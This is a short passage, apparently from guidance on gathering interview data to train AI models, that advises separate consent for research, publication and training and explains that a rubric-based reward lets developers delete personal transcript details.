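A developer should ask for separate consent for research, publication and training. Someone may be happy to help researchers understand what people value but not want a model to learn from a story about their sister. The developer should also tell participants before the interview how long they have to withdraw, because deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

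The choice of training signal also affects privacy. A developer who uses a verbal reward model has to keep the interview transcripts, while one who uses a rubric needs to keep only the criteria. The participant could check that the criteria match what they meant, and the developer could then delete personal details, such as a story about the participant's sister.
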